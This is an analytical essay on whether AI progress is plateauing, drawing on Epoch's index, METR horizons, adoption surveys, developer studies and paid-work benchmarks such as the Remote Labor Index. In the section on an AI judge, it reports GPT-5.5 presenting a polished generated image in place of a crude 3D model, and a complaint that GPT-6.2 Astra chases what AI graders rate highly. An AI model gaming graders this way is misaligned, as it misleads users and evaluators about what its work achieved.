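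If one company paused, even OpenAI, the best public score would probably keep rising, with some delay. OpenAI set 11 of the 15 records on Epoch's index between September 2024 and November 2026. Removing all its models from Epoch's list lowers the best score on 1 June 2026 from 161.7 to 157.7, a difference of about three and a half months of progress at the recent pace, though this ignores anything rivals learned from OpenAI. To look like a plateau, a pause would have to include most of the leading developers and last much longer than the pauses of 2026.

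A chip shortage is harder to spot, because companies rarely announce that they could not train a model, but prices can hint at one. In July, Wiblin reported in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that renting an NVIDIA H100, a chip from 2022, cost 50% more than in December. Over the previous decade, the price of a given amount of computing had fallen by about 30% a year. He thinks demand for AI is growing even faster than the supply of chips.

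High prices do not prove that a shortage is holding back capabilities, and scores kept rising in 2026. A forecaster would also want evidence that computing capacity is growing more slowly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. They see some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. A shortage of electricity would instead leave companies with chips in storage, waiting for data centres that can power them.

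A shortage matters more the longer it lasts. A few slow quarters between chip generations are little evidence for or against the transformative view, but a permanent fall in the growth of computing power would damage it, since *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to computing.

### The false alarm of 2023 and 2024

Epoch's index has already produced one convincing false plateau, in early 2024, just before progress sped up. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it for 352 days. Claude 3 Opus then beat it by 0.3 points, far less than the error on either score. By June 2024 the record stood at 130, a gain of 3.8 points in 15 months. (The gain was 4.2 points in an earlier edition of the index, because scores shift when Epoch recalculates them.) The record then rose by 20 points in under 14 months.

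Three months without a new record is unremarkable. From September 2024 to November 2026 there were 14 gaps between records, which averaged 56 days. The longest was 104 days, between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

For longer stretches, suppose that records arrive at random at the same average rate. The chance that any one gap lasts longer than t days is then e^(−t/56). About 13 gaps fit into two years, which gives the following rough chances of a false alarm while progress continues as before:

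| Time without a record | Chance for a single gap | Chance of at least one in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4% | 40% |
| 9 months | 0.8% | 10% |
| 12 months | 0.2% | 2% |

These figures are probably too high for the recent period, because random arrivals would typically have produced a gap of about six months by now. But the figures also depend on companies continuing to release top models as often as they do today. Companies released them less often in 2023, which resulted in a gap of nearly a year.

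Wiblin describes another reason for long lulls. On Anthropic's internal version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview produced roughly six months of progress in three months, then progress returned to its earlier pace over the next two. He suspects that the jump came from the model's size, since Mythos is rumoured to be about five times as large as Anthropic's previous models. If companies train a new largest model only every year or two, progress will look fast when one arrives and slower in between.

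Counting records has its own weakness, because a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. GPT-5 Pro set a record by beating GPT-5 by 0.3 points. A threshold should therefore use points gained, as the one proposed earlier does. It requires the yearly gain to stay below half its previous level for 18 months.

That threshold would have avoided the false alarm by only two days, so 18 months is a minimum. The 18 months after GPT-4's release ended on 14 September 2024. On 11 September the gain was still 3.8 points, or about 2.5 a year, which is less than half of the 8 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period before April 2024. The next day OpenAI released o1-mini, which scored 136.6 and raised the gain to 10.5 points.

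Half the recent pace is 7 points a year, or 10.5 points in the 18 months from November 2026. The count should start from the trend value of 168 instead of the record of 174, because even normal progress would look slow if measured from one unusually good model. The index would therefore show a plateau if no model had passed 178.5 by the middle of May 2028. A year without a new record would justify looking earlier for pauses, shortages and saturated benchmarks.

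### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

Sceptics can object that there is no need to wait 18 months if the curve already shows a slowdown. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made that case in February in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The fitted curve's bend, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

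Ge and colleagues' S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But the comparison is unfair, as they acknowledge. They chose the curve that minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. When errors are measured in the horizon itself, missing a three-hour horizon by 20 minutes counts 400 times as much as missing a two-minute horizon by one minute, even though the one-minute miss is much larger in proportion. The curve's shape therefore depends mainly on the newest few models. Ge and colleagues also judged each curve on the same data it was fitted to, which can favour the S-curve because it has an extra parameter to adjust.

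The simple S-curve's forecast failed almost immediately. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the bend, here June 2025. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, released on either side of that month, had horizons of about 110 and 137 minutes, which implies a ceiling of around four hours. If the newer tasks raise all horizons as much as they raised GPT-5's, the ceiling is six or seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on the date printed on the paper, 5 February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

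Such curves fail easily because early data contain very little information about the ceiling. An S-curve has the formula

h(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the bend and k is the early growth rate. Long before the bend, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the formula is almost the same as L × e^(k(t − t₀)), which is ordinary exponential growth. When the S-curve has reached 5% of its ceiling, it is only 5% below that exponential. When it has reached half, it is 50% below. With a doubling time of four months, getting from 5% to half takes about 17 months. For most of that time the shortfall is smaller than the 56% by which GPT-5's horizon changed when METR changed its tasks.

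Doubling the ceiling of a logistic curve and moving its bend one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged. Small differences in the data therefore give very different ceilings, which is why METR declines to fit a logistic trend. METR also says it has seen no evidence of slowing, which rules out a ceiling close to today's values but not a higher one.

Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model, which improves with more data and size, and one for reasoning. They prove that the product of several successive S-curves can grow roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. A long exponential trend could therefore be a series of separate advances, each with its own limit, and it would end when no new advance arrived in time. They put the bend for base models in November 2024 and the bend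 for reasoning in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's trend until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

By then both forecasts were already too low. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that time horizons doubled every seven months. Starting from GPT-5's 3 hours 34 minutes, that rate gives about six and a half hours in February 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 managed nearly twice that. METR's tasks are too short to show whether horizons levelled off after July, but Epoch's index rose by 11.5 points between June and November 2026, about twice as fast as its trend. The index does not measure hours, and five months is a short time, but it shows no sign of the predicted plateau.

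Progress may still depend on new breakthroughs. Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. Anyone who holds their view after 2026 needs to explain which advance has replaced reasoning as the source of progress, or why reasoning can yield more gains than they estimated.

### What a plateau would do to each view

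Suppose a real plateau of 18 months, starting before AI has automated AI research, has a 10% chance under the transformative view and a 40% chance under the normal-technology view. These numbers are invented, but they reflect how differently the two views depend on progress. If the plateau happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.25, and someone who began with 20% confidence in the transformative view would end with about 6%. If the 18 months pass without a plateau, the ratio is 1.5 (90% divided by 60%), and confidence rises to 27%. Continued progress is only mild evidence for the transformative view because Narayanan and Kapoor also allow for it.

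A plateau would be stronger evidence against the transformative view if it began after AI had taken over most AI research. Before then, defenders of that view can say that the feedback loop has not started, but afterwards they would have to explain why it is producing so little. A plateau at either time would rule out one way the normal-technology view could be wrong, but it would not show that the barriers to adoption are as high as Narayanan and Kapoor think.

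Uncertainty about the cause of a flat line weakens the evidence. If each view also gives a 20% chance to a flat line caused by a long industry-wide pause, a flat line of unknown cause has a 30% chance under the transformative view and 60% under the normal-technology view. The ratio rises to 0.5, and confidence in the transformative view falls from 20% to 11% instead of 6%. If the forecaster knows that a pause caused the flat line, the ratio is 1 and confidence should stay at 20%. It might rise a little, because developers are more likely to pause when their models do alarming things, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

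A deliberate pause gives little evidence about what is technically feasible, because nobody trains the next large model to find out whether it is much better than the last. Chip makers keep producing chips during a pause, and researchers may still find better methods, so the first model trained afterwards could make up much of the lost time. A forecaster should move the expected dates later but not change the estimate of what AI can eventually do.

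## Reading adoption alongside capability

If AI stopped improving, existing AI could still have large economic effects as people and firms kept finding uses for it. Any further economic change from AI would have to come from this diffusion, as the normal-technology view expects. A capability plateau is therefore more informative when adoption continues.

Continued adoption also helps to identify the cause of a plateau. An investment crash or a strict new law would probably slow both the training of new models and the use of old ones. If use and spending keep growing, developers still have the money and a reason to build better models, so a flat line is more likely to mean that they can't. (An industry-wide pause in training is an exception, because customers could carry on using the existing models.)

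The earlier example gave a plateau a 10% chance under the transformative view and a 40% chance under the normal-technology view. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that adoption keeps rising in 80% of plateaus under the normal-technology view but in only half under the transformative view, where an outside shock is a more likely cause. A plateau with rising adoption then has a 5% chance under the transformative view and a 32% chance under the normal-technology view, so seeing one lowers confidence in the transformative view from 20% to about 4%. If adoption stalls too, the chances are 5% and 8%, and confidence falls only to about 14%.

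| Capability | Adoption | Transformative view | Normal-technology view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Expects this until AI automates research | Expects this too, with output following slowly |
| Rising | Flat | Survives for a while, since AI companies can automate their own research without outside customers | Gains support on barriers to adoption, though it expects a slow spread and not a halt |
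| Flat | Rising | Suffers most, because the research loop has stalled without an obvious outside cause | Gains most, because further effects must come from diffusion |
| Flat | Flat | Suffers, but less if one shock caused both | Looks right about speed, but AI may matter less than electricity did |

In late 2026 capability and adoption are both rising, as both views expect. The speed and depth of adoption, and what people produce with AI, are more informative.

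### Counting the firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and about 20,000 answer. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". According to Dror Poleg, who charts the series, the bureau broadened the question on 17 November to cover AI use in any business function.

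Joining the two series overstates the growth in adoption. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at around 9% in mid-2025 and 18% at the end of the year. A doubling in about six months would meet the threshold proposed earlier, a doubling within 12 months, but much of the rise came from the new wording of the survey question. Allen found that reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing when the question changed, presumably because many manufacturers use AI in the office but not on the production line.

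The new series has grown steadily since then. It ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed, reporting on a government working paper, gives just over 21% for the second quarter. At that pace, the share would double in a little over two years.

The bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, which could give early notice of a jump. Firms used to be too optimistic. In the third quarter of 2023, their answers implied growth of over 25% in six months, but actual growth was 14%. Their expectations were more accurate by late 2025, when just over 20% expected to use AI and just over 21% did. In the first months of 2026, between 20% and 23% expected to use it within six months, so they did not foresee a sudden change.

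Other surveys give much higher figures for the same period. Allen compares the bureau's 18% with an Atlanta Fed survey of executives, which implies that 78% of the labour force works at firms that use AI. He thinks most of the difference comes from whom each survey counts. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers, and large firms use AI more.

That explanation seems incomplete. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that the 18% rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Weighting therefore closes only 14 points of a 60-point gap. The rest must come from other differences, such as who answers and how much use they think is worth reporting. Following one survey over time is safer than comparing levels between surveys.

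### From trying AI to handing over work

A worker who asked a chatbot one question in March and a worker who uses AI all day both count as users in the broadest surveys. Narrower questions give much lower figures:

| Measure, US workers | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 40% (Q2 2025) | 52% (Q2 2026) |
| Use generative AI for their job | 33% (Q3 2024) | 45% (Q2 2026) |
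| Used it for work in the past week | 28% (Q3 2024) | 39% (Q2 2026) |
| Use AI at work daily | 8% (Q2 2025) | 16% (August 2026) |
| Share of work hours in which AI assists | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (Q2 2026) |
| Share of work hours that AI saves | 1.6% (late 2024) | 2.2% (Q2 2026) |

The figures for daily use and for use a few times a year come from the polling company Gallup, as reported in Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. The others come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of American adults organised by Bick, Blandin and Deming. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* gives the share who use AI for their job, and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the weekly and hourly figures.

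Dividing hours saved by hours assisted gives a rough measure of how useful AI is while people are using it. In late 2024, workers saved about 23 minutes per hour of assisted work. By mid-2026 they saved about 21 minutes, even though the models were much better. This gives no sign that better models save more time per hour of use, but the evidence is weak because workers estimate the savings themselves and newer users may be less skilled.

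The hours measure will also become less reliable as people delegate more. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, ask workers how long they spent actively using AI. Someone who spends five minutes briefing an AI agent and leaves it to work for three hours would report five minutes.

Delegated work matters most to the transformative view, and it is the hardest kind of use to measure. Anthropic sorts uses of Claude into augmentation, where a person and the AI work together, and automation, where the person hands over the whole task. But its data cover only its own customers, and a tally of delegated tasks would count a short email the same as a week of engineering.

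AI use is also spread thinly across tasks. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations. But a majority of the people who do a task use AI for it in fewer than 3% of work tasks, and the share doesn't reach 70% for any task. Only about 17% of medical secretaries use AI, although a common measure of occupational exposure predicts 61%. The paper points to privacy rules and the consequences of errors in this kind of work. It also found that people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did, so use per worker will probably grow even if few new people start.

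One group of surveys suggests that workplace use of AI may already be falling. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab wrote in its research note *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) that some recent work showed a "reversal" of the upward trend. The lab's Adoption Monitor, *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, attributes that finding to Hartley and colleagues and notes that use is still rising in the other two surveys it follows.

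The fall looks less serious alongside earlier data. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, put workplace use in the mid-to-high 30s at the end of 2025. It had been roughly 30% a year before, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Use therefore rose over the year, and the fall was probably from a higher reading in between. In the Real-Time Population Survey, use also dipped, from 33% to 31% in late 2024, and then rose for six quarters in a row. A real reversal should appear in several surveys and last for more than one reading.

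Executives expect the number of firms using AI to grow slowly. In the surveys that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks, a net 4% of firms expect to start using AI over the next three years, and firms in most countries expect to use generative AI less. If they are right, most growth in adoption will have to come from existing users doing more with AI.

### Weekly users and revenue

OpenAI periodically announces how many people use ChatGPT each week. The number shows how fast a product can reach people, but it covers homework and recipes as well as paid work, and it counts each person once however much they use it. It also cannot exceed the number of people online, so when it levels off, existing users may still be using ChatGPT more.

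AI companies' revenue has no such ceiling, and it shows that someone thought AI worth paying for. But revenue can grow much faster than output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per developer grew by a factor of about 20, while the number of code changes per developer grew by a factor of 1.7.

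To Anthropic, this customer looks like explosive growth. The factor of 1.7 is more relevant to a forecaster interested in the economy, though it measures only activity. Revenue is best read as a sign of what buyers expect to gain. If they keep paying for several years, they are probably getting something in return.

### From code to products and profits

In June 2025 the software company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within 12 months. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before they are added to the product. He and his colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

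AI probably caused only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and compared it with the output in the same month of coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Averaged over all the months since adoption, the estimates range from 14% to 42%, depending on the method. They think the lowest estimates understate an effect that grows with practice. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and it had roughly doubled after nine months.

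The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But nobody measured what the extra code was worth to customers. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI budgets and had many new projects. In code begun before 2022, the effect was about 12% and not statistically significant. He and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

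Human review did not keep up with the growth in code. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo changes more often than before, which is reassuring, but that measure would miss defects that take a year to cause trouble.

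In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI tools on developers' output, from lines of code to finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases (versions for users).

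Their explanation is that AI speeds up some stages of production while people still do the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with two equally important inputs shows what this implies:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the work AI speeds up, H is human effort at the next stage, and both start at 1. The exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Making A infinite raises it by only 26%, because the human stage then limits output. A firm in this position would gain more from faster reviewing than from any further improvement in writing code.

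Customer demand may be another limit. Demirer and colleagues studied four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps on most of them but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, but the data are not enough to tell which.

The study has its own limitations. Developers chose when to adopt AI, and the data leave out most software that companies build for internal use. The study also counts releases without measuring how much each one contains, so the 30% could understate the gain.

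Earnings have changed even less. McKinsey, a consulting firm, surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026 (IDM, *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*). Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report that 37% credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as a year earlier. Over the same year, the share whose organisations were expanding AI across the business rose from 38% to 44%. At companies with over $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of AI agents across the business rose from 27% to 40%. Four in five respondents said AI made them more productive.

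The flat 37% is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents gave their own estimates, and few companies can isolate AI's effect on profit. A yes-or-no measure also misses growth among firms that already benefit. A company whose gain rose from 1% of earnings to 4% would count the same in both years. However, the share reporting a "significant" benefit of at least 5% of earnings also stayed flat, at about 6%, which makes large hidden gains less likely. The respondents also do not represent the average business, since nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly use AI, far above the Census Bureau's figure for US firms.

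### Bottlenecks or a delay

Economists can interpret the gap between activity and output in two ways. One is that the gap will last, because people still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade someone to use it. Making code easier to produce does little to help with these tasks, and having more code can make checking harder.

The other reading is that firms have not yet reorganised in the way factory owners had to before electricity raised their productivity. The Economist adds the case of personal computers, which raised productivity growth only once firms, especially retailers, changed how they did business. The growing gains at the company in He and colleagues' study fit this account, as does the company's move to automated review within months.

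Either reading is consistent with the normal-technology view, though the second implies larger effects eventually. Defenders of the transformative view can add that AI will take over the human stages too, so firms won't need decades to reorganise their staff around it. The software company may be an early example, but only if its AI reviewers catch the mistakes that people used to catch.

Longer studies of the same developers would help separate these accounts. In Demirer and colleagues' data, releases per commit have fallen to about 46% of their earlier level (1.3 divided by 2.8). If the gap is only a delay, that ratio should recover among developers who adopted AI early, as their firms adjust. If it stays low for several years, the bottleneck is probably lasting. Records of defects and outages in code that no person reviewed would show whether automated review removed a bottleneck or just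 hid problems.

Researchers also need to compare firms that reorganise with similar firms that don't. Nearly three quarters of McKinsey's best performers had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the other firms. That is encouraging, but there were only 92 best performers, and McKinsey picked them by their results. Well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money. A large company could make a much fairer comparison by introducing the same redesign in its divisions at different times, in random order.

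The hardest part is separating the effect of firms learning to use models from the effect of the models improving. He and colleagues tried to measure the effect of each major model release, but a made-up release in August 2025 appeared to have just as large an effect, because use was rising throughout. A capability plateau would remove most of this problem, because any further rise in output per user would have to come from people and firms learning to use the models better.

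## Measuring success and reliability on samples of paid work

Adoption figures show how much people use AI, but not how much of a job it could do alone. Testers can measure this more directly by giving an AI agent work that a client has already paid a professional to do, then judging whether the client would have accepted the agent's version. For the transformative view to be right, AI must pass such tests across most remote work within years. Scores could also rise under the normal-technology view, but dependable work would come much later.

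### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, published the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in October 2025. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and dropped those that a standard test could not handle. For example, they dropped local photography because it needs somebody on site, and search engine optimisation because it takes time to show results.

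For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours each through Upwork, and bought samples of their past work for about $41 apiece. After discarding more than half of these samples and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 categories. They keep 230 of the projects private so that developers cannot train models on them.

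Each project consists of a written brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The professionals also reported their hours and prices. The mean project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the median took 11.5 hours and cost $200, because a few very large projects pull up the means. In one public example, a freelancer had to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, based on photographs. This took 60 hours, according to Epoch AI's report *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

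An AI agent gets the brief and the files, works alone and submits its work. Three people compare it with the professional's deliverable and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects where the majority votes yes. Mazeika and colleagues decided against detailed checklists because a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

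Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because judges agree easily when almost every project fails, as happened in the first tests. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as AI's work becomes more complex, and they suggest using more experienced judges and giving them more time.

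The RLI omits a lot of remote work, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent could do all of it. None of its projects involve talking to the client or working in a team, and it leans towards design, video, audio and other work that judges can inspect in a browser. Its score also gives a small logo the same weight as a $10,000 project. In the first tests, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the total pay, so it succeeded mainly on cheaper projects.

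### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* had the following scores in July 2026. The number of accepted projects can be calculated from each rate.

| System | Automation rate | Projects accepted, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
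| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Some reports give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that judges had evaluated only 218 of its projects when the US government restricted access to the model. 16.1% corresponds to 35 successes out of 218, and 15.8% to 38 out of 240, so 15.8% appears to be the final score on the whole set.

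Scale Labs publishes no error ranges for these rates. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, the 95% range would be roughly 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and about 1% to 5% for Manus. The rise is therefore too large to be explained by chance, but the order of the models near the bottom means little, since a single project changes a model's rate by 0.4 percentage points.

Part of the rise came from giving agents more time and resources. At first, agents could spend at most $30 per project and, according to Brand and Burnham, had one hour in total. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says the newest models had up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. A second agent also criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised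 it until the second accepted it or the budget ran out.

More time and software did not achieve much by themselves, since Claude Opus 4.5 already had both and scored under 4%. But no model on the leaderboard has scores both with and without the critic, so nobody can tell how much of the later increase the critic explains. This matters for extrapolation, because any gain from adding a critic comes only once, but it doesn't matter for judging what AI can do now.

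The July leaderboard predates GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so Fable 5's 15.8% is probably out of date as a measure of the best AI. The next RLI results will show whether the steep rise continued.

### An AI judge that passes too much

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI agent that opens both deliverables in real programs and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The developers set the pass mark so that the agent's verdicts matched the human judges' on four older models, whose combined automation rate was 3.3%.

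It then overrated two newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, 2.9 times as many as the human judges did, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, 2.3 times as many. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A forecaster who relied on it would have known which model was best but would have thought the pass rate had risen from about 3% to nearly 19%, when it had actually risen to about 8%.

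The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge fails because inspecting this work takes skills that AI agents lack. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. Anyone who opened the 3D model could see this, but a judge that cannot reliably operate the software will assess the work by the picture.

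The critic may have made the problem worse. Only the newer models had one, and if an agent revises its work until one AI reviewer approves it, the next AI reviewer will probably rate it highly too. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes the related complaint that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. If he is right, AI judges will become less reliable as models improve, and their errors will make progress look faster than it is.

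### Longer projects are not harder for AI

METR's time horizons depend on success rates falling as tasks get longer. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the RLI were about the same or slightly higher for tasks that had taken the professional longer, so a time horizon can't be measured from these results.

The hours a project takes a professional can have little to do with how hard it is for AI. Current models cannot reliably transcribe music or try out a game as it runs, though a skilled person can do either quickly. But the models can finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

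Each model had only 15 to 38 successes, so a modest decline in success on longer tasks could go undetected, and the professionals reported their own hours. But a decline as steep as the one METR finds on software tasks would probably show up. Time horizons are therefore a poor guide to architecture or video production, even if they describe programming well.

### GDPval, APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam

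Other developers have built their own samples of paid work, with very different results. Brand and Burnham compared the RLI with GDPval, from OpenAI, and APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor:

| | RLI | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Real freelance projects | Written by experts in 44 occupations | Written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers |
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
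| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Grader | People compare AI's work with a professional's | People compare AI's work with a professional's | AI checks the answer against a list of facts |
| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

Taken alone, GDPval results in February suggested that AI could do most office work, while RLI results suggested it could do almost none. Much of the difference comes from the kind of output required. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, which AI does well, and they come with all the necessary materials, neatly organized. RLI projects require many small visual details to be right at the same time.

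The scores also have different meanings. GDPval's 74% combines the 60% of comparisons that the AI won with the 14% that it tied. With that many ties, two equally good professionals would each score 57% against the other, so the AI's work was better than the experts' by this measure. But the expert graders chose which version they preferred, so the score doesn't measure how bad the AI's work was in the 26% of comparisons it lost. A report that lost because it was slightly dull counts the same as one that lost because it contained invented figures.

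APEX-Agents includes irrelevant files with each task, like those on a real office computer. Mercor used AI to make the tasks harder, which may have made them less typical of the job. The benchmark's AI grader is less worrying than the one that failed on the RLI, because it checks for particular facts rather than judging whether a drawing looks professional.

Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of professional assignments that take several steps. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that in November 2026 OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 on the benchmark's partial-credit measure. Partial credit is useful for comparing models that rarely finish the whole job, but it doesn't count finished jobs, so this score can't be compared directly with an automation rate. The comparison was also slightly uneven because Astra's score covered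 all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113 after the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work show that models can earn much of the credit for a task without doing it acceptably. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. A month later Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). These results come from one small organisation with demanding standards, but its tests required models to find the context themselves, as a new colleague would, and most of the larger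 benchmarks do not.

Brand and Burnham conclude that even top scores on the three benchmarks they reviewed would not mean AI could take over whole jobs, because each task is self-contained and the AI gets no client feedback while working. They expect people to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers already do. How much checking people have to do depends on how reliable the AI is.

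### How small failure rates add up

Suppose a job has forty stages, an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the agent will succeed at the whole job about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰). To succeed at nine jobs out of ten, it would need to get each stage right about 99.7% of the time.

An agent that corrects its own mistakes is much more likely to finish the job successfully. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, each stage effectively succeeds 99% of the time and the whole job 67% of the time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the job succeeds 92% of the time. This helps explain why AI did so much better in Redwood Research's tests when its work was easy to check.

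The same reasoning works for hours instead of stages. If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its chance of finishing a task is

probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of 14 minutes. A firm that can accept one failure in a hundred could therefore hand over very little of a "16-hour" agent's work without checking it.

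METR measured an 80% horizon of about 3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The model's 50% horizon is 16 hours or more, so a constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of at least 5 hours. Success therefore declines sooner than it would if random slips were the only problem. METR's S-shaped curve, drawn through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3 hours, reaches 99% only at about 4 minutes. That figure is unreliable because one or two faulty tasks can decide an estimate at 99%, but it suggests that the constant-rate figure of 14 minutes is too high.

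The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ. Some short tasks are beyond the model, as GPT-5's results showed. A second attempt or a careful reviewer can fix a random slip, but running the agent again doesn't help with a task it never gets right. If failures always fall on the same tasks, though, an employer can learn to give those tasks to a person.

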